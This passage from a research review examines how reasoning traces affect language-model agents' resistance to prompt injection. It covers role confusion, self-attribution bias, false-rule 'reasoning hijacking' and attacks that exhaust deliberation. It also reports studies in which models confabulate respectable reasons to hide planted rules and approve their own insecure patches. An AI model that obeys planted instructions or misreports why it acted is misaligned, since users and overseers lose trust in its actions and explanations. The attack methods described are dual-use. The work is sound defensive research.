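gpt-oss-20b can identify its own messages from the tag alone, although Ye and colleagues first found style overriding the tag in this same model. These findings can both be true if the tag is a weak cue that determines how the model identifies neutral text but is overridden when the text's style strongly resembles another role's. The role probes also depend on tags having some effect on neutral text. Li and colleagues studied assistant messages, not reasoning traces, so they leave open how strong the reasoning tag is. Training seems to determine whether a model has such a mark,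 since Qwen3.8-27B has one and Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same architecture, does not.

### Errors under a different label

If models trust their own reasoning, they should be slower to challenge a false statement in it than the same statement from someone else. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested this by inserting a wrong intermediate result into an agent's thoughts and asking it to audit its reasoning. They then presented the same words as a user message, a tool response or an entry in the system's memory, and counted how often the agent explicitly called the result wrong.

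On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never did so when the error appeared only in its own thoughts. It did so 60% of the time when the error came back as a user message, 87% as a memory entry, and only 3% as a tool response. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose from 17% to 43% for a user message or tool response and to 70% for a memory entry. Repetition alone does not explain the change, because a second copy placed in the agent's thoughts raised the rate by only 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

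Chen and colleagues also measured how often a wrong claim ended up in the final answer. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B could otherwise solve, it adopted the claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from any outside source. This is close to the comparison needed to test the second view, since only the claim's apparent author changed and the wording stayed the same. However, adding one sentence that told the model to trust its memory raised adoption of outside claims from 3.3% to 70%.

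The effect on flagging errors was smaller in reasoning models. The gpt-oss-20b model already flagged 77% of the errors in its own thoughts, and relabelling them made no significant difference. DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error in a small test, whatever the label. Each main comparison used only 30 problems, and the researchers had selected problems on which the model had failed to correct the error when it wasn't asked to look for one. The models also often recalculated the right answer without comment, so a model that didn't mention an error had not always accepted it.

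### How models judge their own actions

Researchers have also tested whether models are lenient towards what they have already done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions, presented either in a user message in a new conversation or in the model's own turn. Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own turn.

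The bias was strongest for bad work. When GPT-5 rated its own code patches in a new conversation, a patch that passed the tests had a 0.99 probability of outscoring one that failed. That probability fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in an earlier turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single turn. Most of the decline came from GPT-5 rating failing patches higher.

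In one experiment, the researchers planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches. They kept the cases in which a model had followed the comments and asked that model to review its patch. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared in their own turn. An agent that has forwarded the customer list may therefore also be bad at judging whether it should have done so.

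Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias depended on the patch appearing in the model's own turn and on the model having actually written it. It was much weaker, and often absent, for patches written by other models. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that stated authorship had a larger effect, though on a very different task. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale. They then asked again, adding a note that credited the model itself, the user or another AI with an answer the model had not preferred. They counted the model as committed if it now gave that answer a higher probability than its original one.

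In the older models, the attributed author of an answer made a large difference. GPT-4o committed to 91% of the answers attributed to itself, 44% of those attributed to the user and 17% of those attributed to another AI. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%. Much of the effect depended on the word "your" in the note about a previous answer.

The gaps were much smaller in the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer. The difference between the model itself and another AI ranged from 5 percentage points in GPT-5.4 to 27 in Qwen-3.7-Max, compared with 31 to 74 in the older group. Models' deference to their own earlier statements therefore seems to vary with how developers build them, and it may be declining. The newer models were mostly also more capable, so age alone may not explain the difference. The models in both groups answered without writing out their reasoning.

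Wang and Koch then gave the models that had committed to the planted answer an argument for their original answer. Seven of the eight models kept the planted answer in 26% to 47% of cases, and the eighth kept it in 86%. In the models with enough cases to compare, the attributed author no longer mattered. If the same holds for agents, a false source would matter mainly when the agent first accepts a request. Once the request is part of the plan, correcting the source might not be enough to make the agent drop the request.

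### What role confusion predicts for a restatement

Forged reasoning in a web page has the style of reasoning but appears under the tool tag. When an agent restates the planted request in its own trace, the copy has the style and the real tag, and the model has written it. According to the studies above, each of these three features should give the copy more authority, though how much varies between models. The second view therefore predicts that a restatement has the most authority when it contains no sign of where it came from.

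| Form of the request | Real tag | Style | Predicted authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request in the report | Tool | Request | Low in most models |
| Forged reasoning in the report | Tool | Reasoning | Higher |
| Quotation in the trace that names the report | Reasoning | Mixed | High as a fact about the report, low as a task |
| Paraphrase in the trace with no source | Reasoning | Reasoning | Highest |

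The third row shows why attribution should help even though it does not change who is speaking. The attributed quotation only mentions the request, so an agent that trusts it learns what the report contains without gaining a new task. The paraphrase can read as making the request, which gives an agent that trusts it a new task. A quotation also keeps some of the attacker's style, so it should have a lower CoTness than a paraphrase in the agent's own words.

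Naming the wrong source could be worse than naming none. Traces often contain the phrase "The user", which alone accounted for 19 percentage points of the forgery's success on gpt-oss-20b. An agent that wrongly writes "the user also wants the list forwarded" would make the request both sound like reasoning and carry the user's authority.

Under the second view, but not the first, rewriting the trace's copy in formal prose should weaken its influence, even if its meaning and tag stay the same. The drop should be larger in models such as MiniMax-M2.5 than in GLM-5.2, which largely ignored planted reasoning.

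All of this is an inference from related results. In those results, an attacker writes the forged reasoning, arguing that the request is permissible and choosing words to make the model obey. An agent that restates a request in its own reasoning may only note that the request exists, and its wording reflects its own assessment, so the restatement could have less effect.

Text placed directly in the trace is closer to the case in question. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a first-person rule into DeepSeek-R1's thinking to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list. The model continued in the first person and called the rule its own decision. But those words were already in the inserted text, so the model may only have copied them.

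Role confusion also does not always favour the attacker. If an agent trusts whatever sounds like its own thinking, it should trust its doubts as well. If the agent restates the request in its trace and adds that the request came from the report and that the user never asked for it, that objection would have the same authority as any other thought.

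## The case that reasoning helps a model resist planted instructions

According to the third view, writing a planted request into its trace may protect an agent. An agent without reasoning has to start its next tool call as soon as it has read the supplier's report, so it has very little computation to work out what the planted request is and who made it. With a trace, the agent can first note that the report contains a request to forward the customer list, then name the report as the source, check the request against what the user asked for, and leave it out of the plan.

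The agent must put the request into words before it can compare it with anything, so restating the request is part of the check. The restatement effect should therefore be negative when the agent names the source and then makes the comparison. A paraphrase without a source gives the agent much less to check, and the third view gives no reason to expect such a paraphrase to protect the agent.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace of this kind from OpenAI's o1 family, the company's first reasoning models. The prompt was to calculate 66 × 53 and ignore everything inside a marked block, which an attacker had filled with 22 examples in which the answer was always 42. The model copied a passage from the block into its trace and called 42 the "desired answer". It then returned to the instruction to ignore the block,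 did the multiplication and answered 3498.

One hand-picked trace can't show that copying the passage helped, since the model might have ignored the block anyway. The prompt also marked off the untrusted text, which made its source much easier to identify than it would be in a supplier's report.

According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model that resists attacks must be able to divide its context into parts and tell data from instructions. It also needs rules for handling each part, and it must know those rules and apply them to the case at hand. Their experiments show longer reasoning helping only with applying the rules. Role confusion would interfere with the earlier step of telling the parts apart, so a model could reason at length and still apply a valid rule to text from the wrong source.

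### More reasoning, fewer successful attacks

In OpenAI's experiments from January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini used while answering (inference-time compute), most of which went to reasoning. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

In the test closest to an agent's work, each model received a factual question and a web page containing the answer. The researchers had added instructions to the page telling the model to output a particular word instead. As the models reasoned more, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. The outcome was similar in a longer browsing task, where the last of several web results contained the planted instructions.

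On arithmetic problems, attacks worked more often when the attacker supplied more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In one case, where the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the success rate rose before it fell, because the model needed some reasoning to work out that number.

These tasks all had a clear right answer. Extra reasoning did not reliably help against harmful requests, because attackers could reword them until it was unclear whether answering broke any policy. Planted instructions can be similarly ambiguous, because an agent can't be certain, however long it reasons, how much authority a programmer meant to give a README file.

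Wu, Xiang and colleagues replied in July 2025 with *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, which reports experiments on 12 open models. They gave each model a budget of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When a model reached its budget, the software closed the reasoning and asked for a final answer. If a model began to finish early, the software added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

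Each test prompt contained a main instruction, some data, and an unrelated instruction inside the data. The model QwQ-32B ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% of the time with 16,000. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. With more tokens, the models could recognise and apply this rule. The gain may therefore be smaller for an agent whose user only asked for a summary.

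A budget of 100 tokens also differs from no reasoning at all, because it can cut off a trace after the model has restated the instruction but before the model has judged it. If the third view is right, this is the worst place to stop, and the interruption may explain some of the low scores at small budgets.

### When the trace itself is scored

Wu and colleagues then scored the traces instead of the final answers. A trace failed if it contained malicious text, whatever the model went on to answer. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law and explain it with a simple calculation. If every token has at least a small probability *p* of being malicious, then for a trace of *L* tokens,

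*P(at least one malicious token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L*

If *p* is one in ten thousand, for example, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The model's score can therefore collapse without the model becoming any more willing to obey.

Exposed traces are a serious problem when the prompt contains a secret, because a password in a visible trace has leaked even if the final answer omits it. Wu and colleagues consider exposed traces less of a concern for planted instructions, since the attacker usually wants to change the final output.

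On average across the 12 models, malicious text appeared in more traces when budgets were larger, but the final answers followed planted instructions less often. Models can evidently write such text in their reasoning and still not act on it. This does not rule out that restating an instruction makes a model more likely to follow it, because the models that restated an instruction and resisted it might have resisted even more often without the restatement.

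The distinction between trace and answer no longer holds when an agent can call tools while reasoning, as the gpt-oss models can, because a call takes effect before the agent can reconsider. Wu and colleagues simulated this with a prompt that let open models write tool calls inside their traces. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack when its budget was 100 tokens, but about 87% when it was 8,000. These models had no built-in ability to call tools this way, and 100 tokens leave little room to write a call, so the perfect score at that budget may partly reflect a lack of opportunity.

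*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, which may explain why some models gain more from reasoning than others. In its experiments, extra compute added more robustness to models that were already robust, and model size did not explain the pattern. If this proposal is correct, training against attacks and longer reasoning reinforce each other, and a poorly defended model gains little from reasoning.

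### Comparing models with and without reasoning

The simplest test of the third view is to compare an agent's behaviour with thinking on and off. Any difference can be attributed to thinking only if the model, the attack and any safeguards around the model stay the same.

A widely varied set of attacks comes from Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, who ran 35 probes on three reasoning models and three models without reasoning. The attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the others. The differences between types of attack were much larger:

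| Type of attack | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to write harmful browser scripts | 33% | 4% |
| Requests for malware | 84% | 66% |
| Prompt injection | 67% | 58% |
| A string of characters added to the end of a request | 8% | 30% |
| An automated search for jailbreaks | 31% | 63% |

Even within one type of attack, reasoning models were sometimes more vulnerable than their ordinary counterparts and sometimes less. The automated search succeeded 4% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 82% on its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. But it succeeded 48% of the time on the ordinary Llama model and 26% on NVIDIA's reasoning version.

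This comparison pairs separately trained models instead of holding the model fixed, and the two Llama models also differ in size. Most of the probes are jailbreaks that a user would type, so they provide little evidence about text planted in a document.

In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Flash, on AgentDojo tasks with thinking off and on. The simplest of their four attacks gives the clearest comparison because it uses fixed wording that presents the planted instruction as a message from the user.

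| Setting | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 12% | 16% |
| Travel | 27% | 44% |
| Slack messages | 47% | 71% |
| Banking | 33% | 66% |

The other three attacks imitate the markers that separate one role from another. Thinking raised the attack success rate in 14 of 16 comparisons across the four attacks and four settings. The two exceptions were attacks on the Slack tasks, and both already worked at least 90% of the time without thinking.

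Deng and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model better at carrying out complex planted goals but not at detecting them. The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. An agent without thinking may try to obey and get a detail wrong, as with the bank transfers that met only Jia and colleagues' looser standard. The arithmetic attack that asked for seven times the right answer could fail in the same way. Thinking could correct such mistakes and raise the attack's success rate even if the agent were no more willing to obey.

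In one recruiting experiment, the model's reasoning trace never included the check. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* tested two versions of Qwen3 30B, one with reasoning and one without, on recommending one of three applicants for a data science job. With ordinary CVs, both chose the best-qualified person, and the reasoning version's trace described the weakest applicant as "clearly unqualified". Hidden instructions in that applicant's CV then led both versions to recommend him.

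The version without reasoning credited Jonas with technical experience he did not have. The reasoning version wrote in its trace, "We must reframe Jonas as the best fit", and built its case on his being a native German speaker applying for a job in Germany. A recruiter comparing this letter with the CV would have found less to object to. The model had treated the planted request as its task and used its reasoning to do it well.

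A second set of hidden instructions included illogical orders, such as presenting a mediocre grade as a strength. The version without reasoning skipped that order. The reasoning version followed it, but wrote in the letter that it had "reframed" one of the applicant's weaknesses, which might alert a reader. The experiment produced no success rates, and the two versions differ in training as well as in whether they reason.

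### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 gives results with and without thinking for three models in three kinds of work. The figures below are the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Work and model | Thinking | No thinking | Thinking, with safeguards | No thinking, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 2.09% | 4.11% |
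| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% | 5.11% | 3.75% |
| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% | 1.46% | 3.82% |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% | 0.25% | 0.43% |
| Browsing, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Browsing, Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Browsing, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% | 0% | 0% |

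The results for Opus 4.8 count against any general claim about thinking. Thinking cut the attack success rate by more than half in coding but raised it by about three quarters in browsing. It helped Sonnet 5 considerably in computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, but made almost no difference elsewhere. The differences for Opus 5 are too small to interpret. In computer use, for instance, every successful attack on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios.

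Within each pair of columns, the model and the safeguards stay the same, but the attack is harder to hold fixed. The coding and browsing tests come closest to using the same attack in both modes. For coding, Anthropic used an automated attacker trained on earlier models and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The browsing test used attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 prepared environments. For computer use, Anthropic optimised the attacker directly against the test scenarios, so the attacks may have differed more between modes.

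Thinking generally mattered less than the safeguards or the choice of model. In coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In browsing, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both in place, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell to 0.08%, with or without thinking. With thinking on and no safeguards, the success rate in browsing was 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5.

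Anthropic tested Mythos 5 only with thinking on. When the model had no safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding and 29.7% of the time in browsing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Fable 5 has the same weights plus additional safeguards, so these figures also give an idea of how Fable 5's underlying model behaves. The attacks differed between the two settings, but the results show that a model can reason and resist nearly every attack in coding, yet still fail often in browsing.

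The Opus 5 card also compares models from several companies on 1,130 attacks from a public red-teaming project. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All the models had thinking on, so the presence of reasoning cannot explain the gap. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI's public service may have included some.

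### Planted text that gives no orders

The deliberation argument depends on the planted text containing something to reject. Suppose the supplier's report instead stated that a delivery counts as late only after 60 days. An agent summarising the supplier's performance might then write that there were no late deliveries, doing what the user asked but using a standard the supplier chose.

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) studied planted text of this sort in *Reasoning Hijacking*. They had models decide whether emails were spam, comments were toxic and film reviews were negative. Another model, acting as the attacker, collected reasons that often support the correct label, picked out some that did not apply to the item, and presented them as the rules for the task. It then argued step by step that the item failed these rules and deserved the opposite label. The user's instruction stayed the same, and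 the planted text did not tell the classifying model to do anything else.

An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Without defences, the false rules succeeded 78% to 93% of the time on Qwen3-4B, depending on the task, and 94% to 96% of the time on Gemma-3-27B. A warning in the prompt had little effect on them. On Qwen3-4B's spam task, it reduced the success rate of a conventional injection from 100% to 64%, but that of the false rules only from 93% to 87%.

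Liu and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train models to ignore commands in data. The false rules succeeded 47% to 59% of the time against StruQ and 15% to 55% against SecAlign. Most conventional attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time, although one reached 85% on spam under SecAlign.

The models did not abandon the user's task. Liu and colleagues added an extra requirement to the user's instruction, such as answering in a particular format, and checked whether Gemma-3-27B met it. Under this attack, the model used the required format 98% of the time, compared with at most 49% under the conventional injections. An agent that checks its plan against the user's request would find nothing wrong, because the two agree.

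To catch the problem, the agent would have to ask who set the standard. It is more likely to ask if it has written "The supplier counts deliveries as late after 60 days" than if it has written "Deliveries are late after 60 days," which reads like an ordinary fact or part of the assignment. Dropping the source from a restatement can therefore cause harm even when the planted text contains no request.

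Part of this attack's success may come from the model copying the wrong label at the end of the planted argument, rather than adopting the false rules. When Liu and colleagues removed the step-by-step argument and left only the rules, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell to between 35% and 62%. False rules can therefore mislead a model on their own, but adding the argument makes the attack much more successful. The main results do not separate runs with thinking from runs without it, and they cover only single judgments, so it is still unclear how far reasoning protects an agent against false rules.

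### Attacks on the deliberation itself

An attacker can also try to use up the reasoning that would have exposed the attack. Zaremba and colleagues' automated attacker sometimes found ways to keep a model busy with an unrelated problem. They also noticed that some reasoning traces became unusually long and unproductive, which they call "nerd sniping". At every requested reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest traces than in those with traces of typical length.

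This is consistent with their main result. The researchers chose how much reasoning to request, and requesting more helped on average. Within each requested level, the model determined how long its trace was, so a confusing attack could have caused both the long trace and the wrong answer.

An attacker can instead try to make the model think less. Zaremba and colleagues used 64 examples and a text meant to shorten the reasoning, which made o1-mini considerably easier to attack, though o1-preview was more resistant. A monitor could look for unusually short traces, but it would have more trouble detecting an agent that reasons at length about the wrong thing.

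Harmless side tasks can divert a model too. Even with 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B followed about a quarter of the unrelated instructions in Wu and colleagues' prompts.

### What switching on thinking changes

Even a perfectly controlled comparison of thinking on and off would not isolate the restatement effect, because turning on thinking adds a whole trace. In that trace, the model may restate the planted instruction, name its source, compare it with the user's request, make a plan and do much else. Thinking may also make the agent more competent at whatever it decides to do.

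An invented example shows how these effects can pull in different directions. Suppose an agent obeys the planted request in 20% of runs with thinking off. With thinking on, half of its traces restate the request. The agent obeys in 15% of the runs with a restatement and 5% of the others, which comes to

*0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10%*

Thinking has halved the attack success rate. Now suppose an experimenter takes the traces that restate the planted instruction, replaces the restatement with a harmless sentence from the same report, and lets the agent continue. If the agent obeys the instruction in 9% of those runs instead of 15%, the restatement effect is +6 percentage points. The restatement made obedience more likely, but the rest of the trace reduced it by a larger amount.

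The 10-point gap between runs with and without a restatement would have overstated the effect. Qwen-Flash could be the reverse case, where restatements help the model resist but better planning helps it carry out the attack when it fails to resist.

The third view leads to a prediction that the on/off figures cannot test. If comparing the planted request with the user's instructions is what protects the agent, then deleting that comparison from a trace should make the agent obey the planted request more often, even when the restatement before it is unchanged.

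## What happens when foreign text is placed inside the reasoning

The three views differ first on what a model does with a passage already in its trace. If repetition or apparent authorship makes a text influential, the passage should shift the rest of the trace towards its content. If reasoning protects the model, the model should be able to recognize that the passage does not belong and discard it.

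Researchers can test how foreign text affects a model's reasoning by writing a passage, called a planted thought, into the trace. They first record the model's normal answers to a question. Then they ask the same question again, but write the passage after the marker that opens the model's reasoning. Alternatively, they cut off an earlier trace partway through and change the last remaining step. They leave out the marker that closes the reasoning, so the model has to continue from the passage but is free to object to it. Because the question is the same, a consistent difference between the new answers and the normal ones must come from the passage.

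Inserting foreign text into the reasoning requires software that lets an outsider write in the trace, so most of the experiments use open models. They also mostly use mathematics and other questions with known answers, where it is easy to tell whether the inserted text did harm.

### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted four kinds of thought into the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. Uninformative thoughts were rambling text that didn't address the problem. Irrelevant thoughts were solutions to an unrelated question, and misdirecting thoughts were solutions to a slightly altered version of the original question. Incorrect thoughts were attempts at the original question that reached a wrong answer.

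The researchers first showed the models each thought next to its question and asked them to judge it. The larger models almost always recognised that an irrelevant thought addressed a different question. All the models had trouble spotting incorrect thoughts, which is hard to do without solving the problem.

When Yang and colleagues planted the same thoughts in the trace, accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by up to 92% of its original level. The models often failed to reject the planted text in the middle of their own reasoning. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, even though the models had easily recognised them when asked.

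Larger models were no safer. With only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought in the trace, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other model families, larger models also did no better, or did worse.

The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures on these short passages. In 28, the model carried on with the wrong question. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but it only checked details within the reasoning it was already following. An agent could similarly confirm the outside address before sending the customer list there, without checking who wanted the list sent.

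A general instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Ending the planted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the model a harmless question and planted one of 200 harmful requests in its trace, with a short justification in the model's own voice. In each of the three families, the smallest model gave harmful answers least often. When the harmful request and a similar justification were in the user's message instead, the larger R1-Distill models were more resistant than the smaller ones. Resistance to a text in the input therefore does not guarantee resistance to it in the trace. But the tests also differed in the user's question, which in the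 second test was the harmful request itself.

### Recovery partway through a trace

A larger set of experiments points the other way. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut the reasoning traces of nine open models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They changed the trace in one of seven ways and sampled eight continuations from each altered version. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated train of thought.

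In most settings, at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem still reached the correct answer. After a paragraph about the American Civil War appeared in one solution, the model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. The two strongest models were still more than 99% accurate when five wrong steps were inserted into the same trace, with the model's own reasoning between them. Adding more bad text therefore does not always increase its influence, although each of these steps was a new error rather than a repetition of the last.

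Recovery took extra work. The Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's traces 167% longer than before, and those of the smallest model 665% longer.

Some of the same R1-Distill models appear in both sets of experiments, so the models alone cannot explain the different results. Yang and colleagues planted each thought at the start of the trace, before the model had any reasoning of its own to return to. Von Recum and colleagues criticise this set-up as unrealistic and closer to a prompt attack. In their own experiments, the model always began on the right problem, and changes near the start did more damage than later ones. They also used only problems that every model had already solved, which makes recovery easier.

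An agent reading the supplier's report falls in between. It may have reasoned about the summary in earlier steps, but the block it writes after opening the report could begin with the planted request.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem to help the models recover. They became more common right after most of the changes and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Adding "Wait" after an unrelated thought near the start of a trace raised the share of logic problems the models mostly got right by about 20 percentage points.

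Of the changes to the trace, paraphrasing it while keeping its content hurt accuracy most consistently. About 15% of sentences in an ordinary trace expressed doubt, compared with 8% in what the models wrote after the paraphrase, where they continued in its more confident style. This supports the third view's claim that explicit checking protects a model, but it also shows that the style of earlier text can suppress the checking. An agent may be less likely to question a planted request if it restates the request in a flat, confident sentence than if it writes "hmm, the report asks for the customer list?"

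### When a model depends on its written reasoning

A model can also ignore an error in its trace without correcting it, because it may be able to reach the answer another way. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in correct solutions, removed everything after it and made the model continue. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, which writes out steps when asked but has no special training in reasoning.

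Across 21,238 continuations, the model silently bypassed the altered step in 45% of cases, corrected it openly in 27%, and carried the error into a wrong answer in 28%. These proportions depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Bypassed | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 87% | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 75% | 42% | 36% | 22% |
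| Hard reasoning | 58% | 37% | 22% | 41% |

The tasks also differed in how the text was altered, so Jia and Mu ran further tests with the same kind of alteration throughout. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 4% of the time in school arithmetic and 65% of the time in harder, multi-step arithmetic. Their explanation is that a model can solve an easy problem without its written steps, but depends on them as the problem approaches the limit of its ability.

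The split between bypassing and correcting is much less certain than the share of errors carried forward. An AI judge sorted the continuations, and rewording its instructions moved the bypass share of one large group from 4% to 89%. Human annotators mostly agreed with the wording that counted more cases as bypasses, so the 45% is probably too low and the 27% too high. On hard reasoning tasks, the annotators attributed 24% of the wrong answers in a random sample to the altered step, compared with 44% under the original labels.

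A 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model carried errors forward less often, in 3% to 17% of cases depending on the task. Training in reasoning may explain the lower rate, but the steps that Jia and Mu altered came after the model's thinking, so it may have been able to rely on its intact reasoning trace instead.

An agent uses its trace to keep track of what remains to be done. A plan with several tool calls may exist only in the trace, unlike a sum, which the agent can recalculate from the question. A request that has entered the plan could therefore affect what the agent does, even in a task as easy for a current agent as summarising a report.

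### Planted rules and the explanations that follow

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, the researchers inserted a rule about what the answer should contain. This is closer to the planted request than wrong steps or unrelated paragraphs, which are not instructions. They asked three open reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose 50 questions for which the models almost always included one particular item. They then inserted a first-person thought with an instruction to leave that item out.

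Some of these planted thoughts contained a plausible reason, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name. Others contained an extreme one, hatred of humans. The researchers collected 45,000 answers, 15,000 of them without a planted thought. When an item was missing from an answer, they asked the model why.

| Model | Item still listed, plausible reason | Item still listed, extreme reason | Planted reason admitted, plausible | Planted reason admitted, extreme |
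|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 8% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 8% | 14% | 1% |

Without a planted thought, the item appeared more than 99% of the time. The rule therefore changed the answer in most cases, and a repugnant reason did not make the models reject it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the extreme version more often, but that version also had stronger wording. It used "must" instead of "should" and stated the ban twice, so the hateful reason may not explain the difference.

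The models usually replaced the planted reason with a respectable one, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The researchers counted an answer as an admission only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so these figures leave out vaguer admissions. In one admission, the model described an instruction in its private thinking. The trace was evidently still available to it, and forgetting cannot explain every failure to disclose. A user who asks an agent why it forwarded the customer list may therefore get a sensible-sounding answer that has nothing to do with the report.

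In their case study about Abraham Lincoln, the researchers also tried the extreme rule in the user's message and in the system prompt. DeepSeek-R1 left Lincoln out wherever the rule was, so location had no visible effect on whether the model obeyed, though a single example cannot rule out an effect. Location clearly affected where the model said the rule came from. When the rule was in the user's message, the model attributed it to the user and said so when asked. When the rule was in the system prompt, the trace attributed it to "the assistant's think section", but the reply gave invented historical criteria. The reply also gave invented criteria when the rule was in the trace. The system prompt had also told the model that its thinking was private, which may have encouraged it to withhold the reason.

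The lists are easy to change with a planted rule. Leaving out Einstein does not contradict the user's request, break a safety rule or cause harm, and the shorter list is still factually correct. A model has far more reason to reject a planted instruction to forward a customer list.

Models also invent explanations when the influence is added to their activations instead of their text. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) recorded the activations a model forms as it prepares to write a haiku about one topic, such as a quark. Ou then added them to the model's activations while it read a request for a haiku about another topic, such as a cellphone. When asked to quote the request, six open models named the injected topic in 47 of 48 model-topic combinations. When a warning included the true topic, the models claimed in some traces that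 the user had made a mistake or changed their mind.

Unlike a planted thought, Ou's method changes how the model understands the user's request and leaves no sentence to read, question or trace to a source. It also requires access to the model's internal computation, which someone who plants text in a supplier's report does not have.

### Whether models notice that a thought is foreign

Experiments with planted thoughts would be weak evidence about restatements if models could tell those thoughts from their own. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent open models on reasoning traces, half of them unaltered. The changes to the rest were often drastic, such as deleting the second half of a trace or replacing all of it with another model's.

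The models detected edits no better than chance when they weren't warned that someone might have edited the trace. A warning usually helped only slightly. The models detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own, which suggests that they look for odd reasoning rather than an unfamiliar author.

The models were much better at detecting inserted steps that were irrelevant to the problem. When Napa and colleagues told the models that a trace contained an irrelevant extra step, the models found it in 43% to 90% of cases. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a step that was related to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, and the models detected the change less often than chance. An attacker might exploit the same weakness by presenting the planted request as part of handling supplier reports.

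Claude Opus 4.5 did better in tests by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). They asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and planted reasoning that favoured the option the model normally rejected. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted position 49% of the time. When asked afterwards, it identified about 35% of the planted passages as foreign and never misidentified its own text as foreign.

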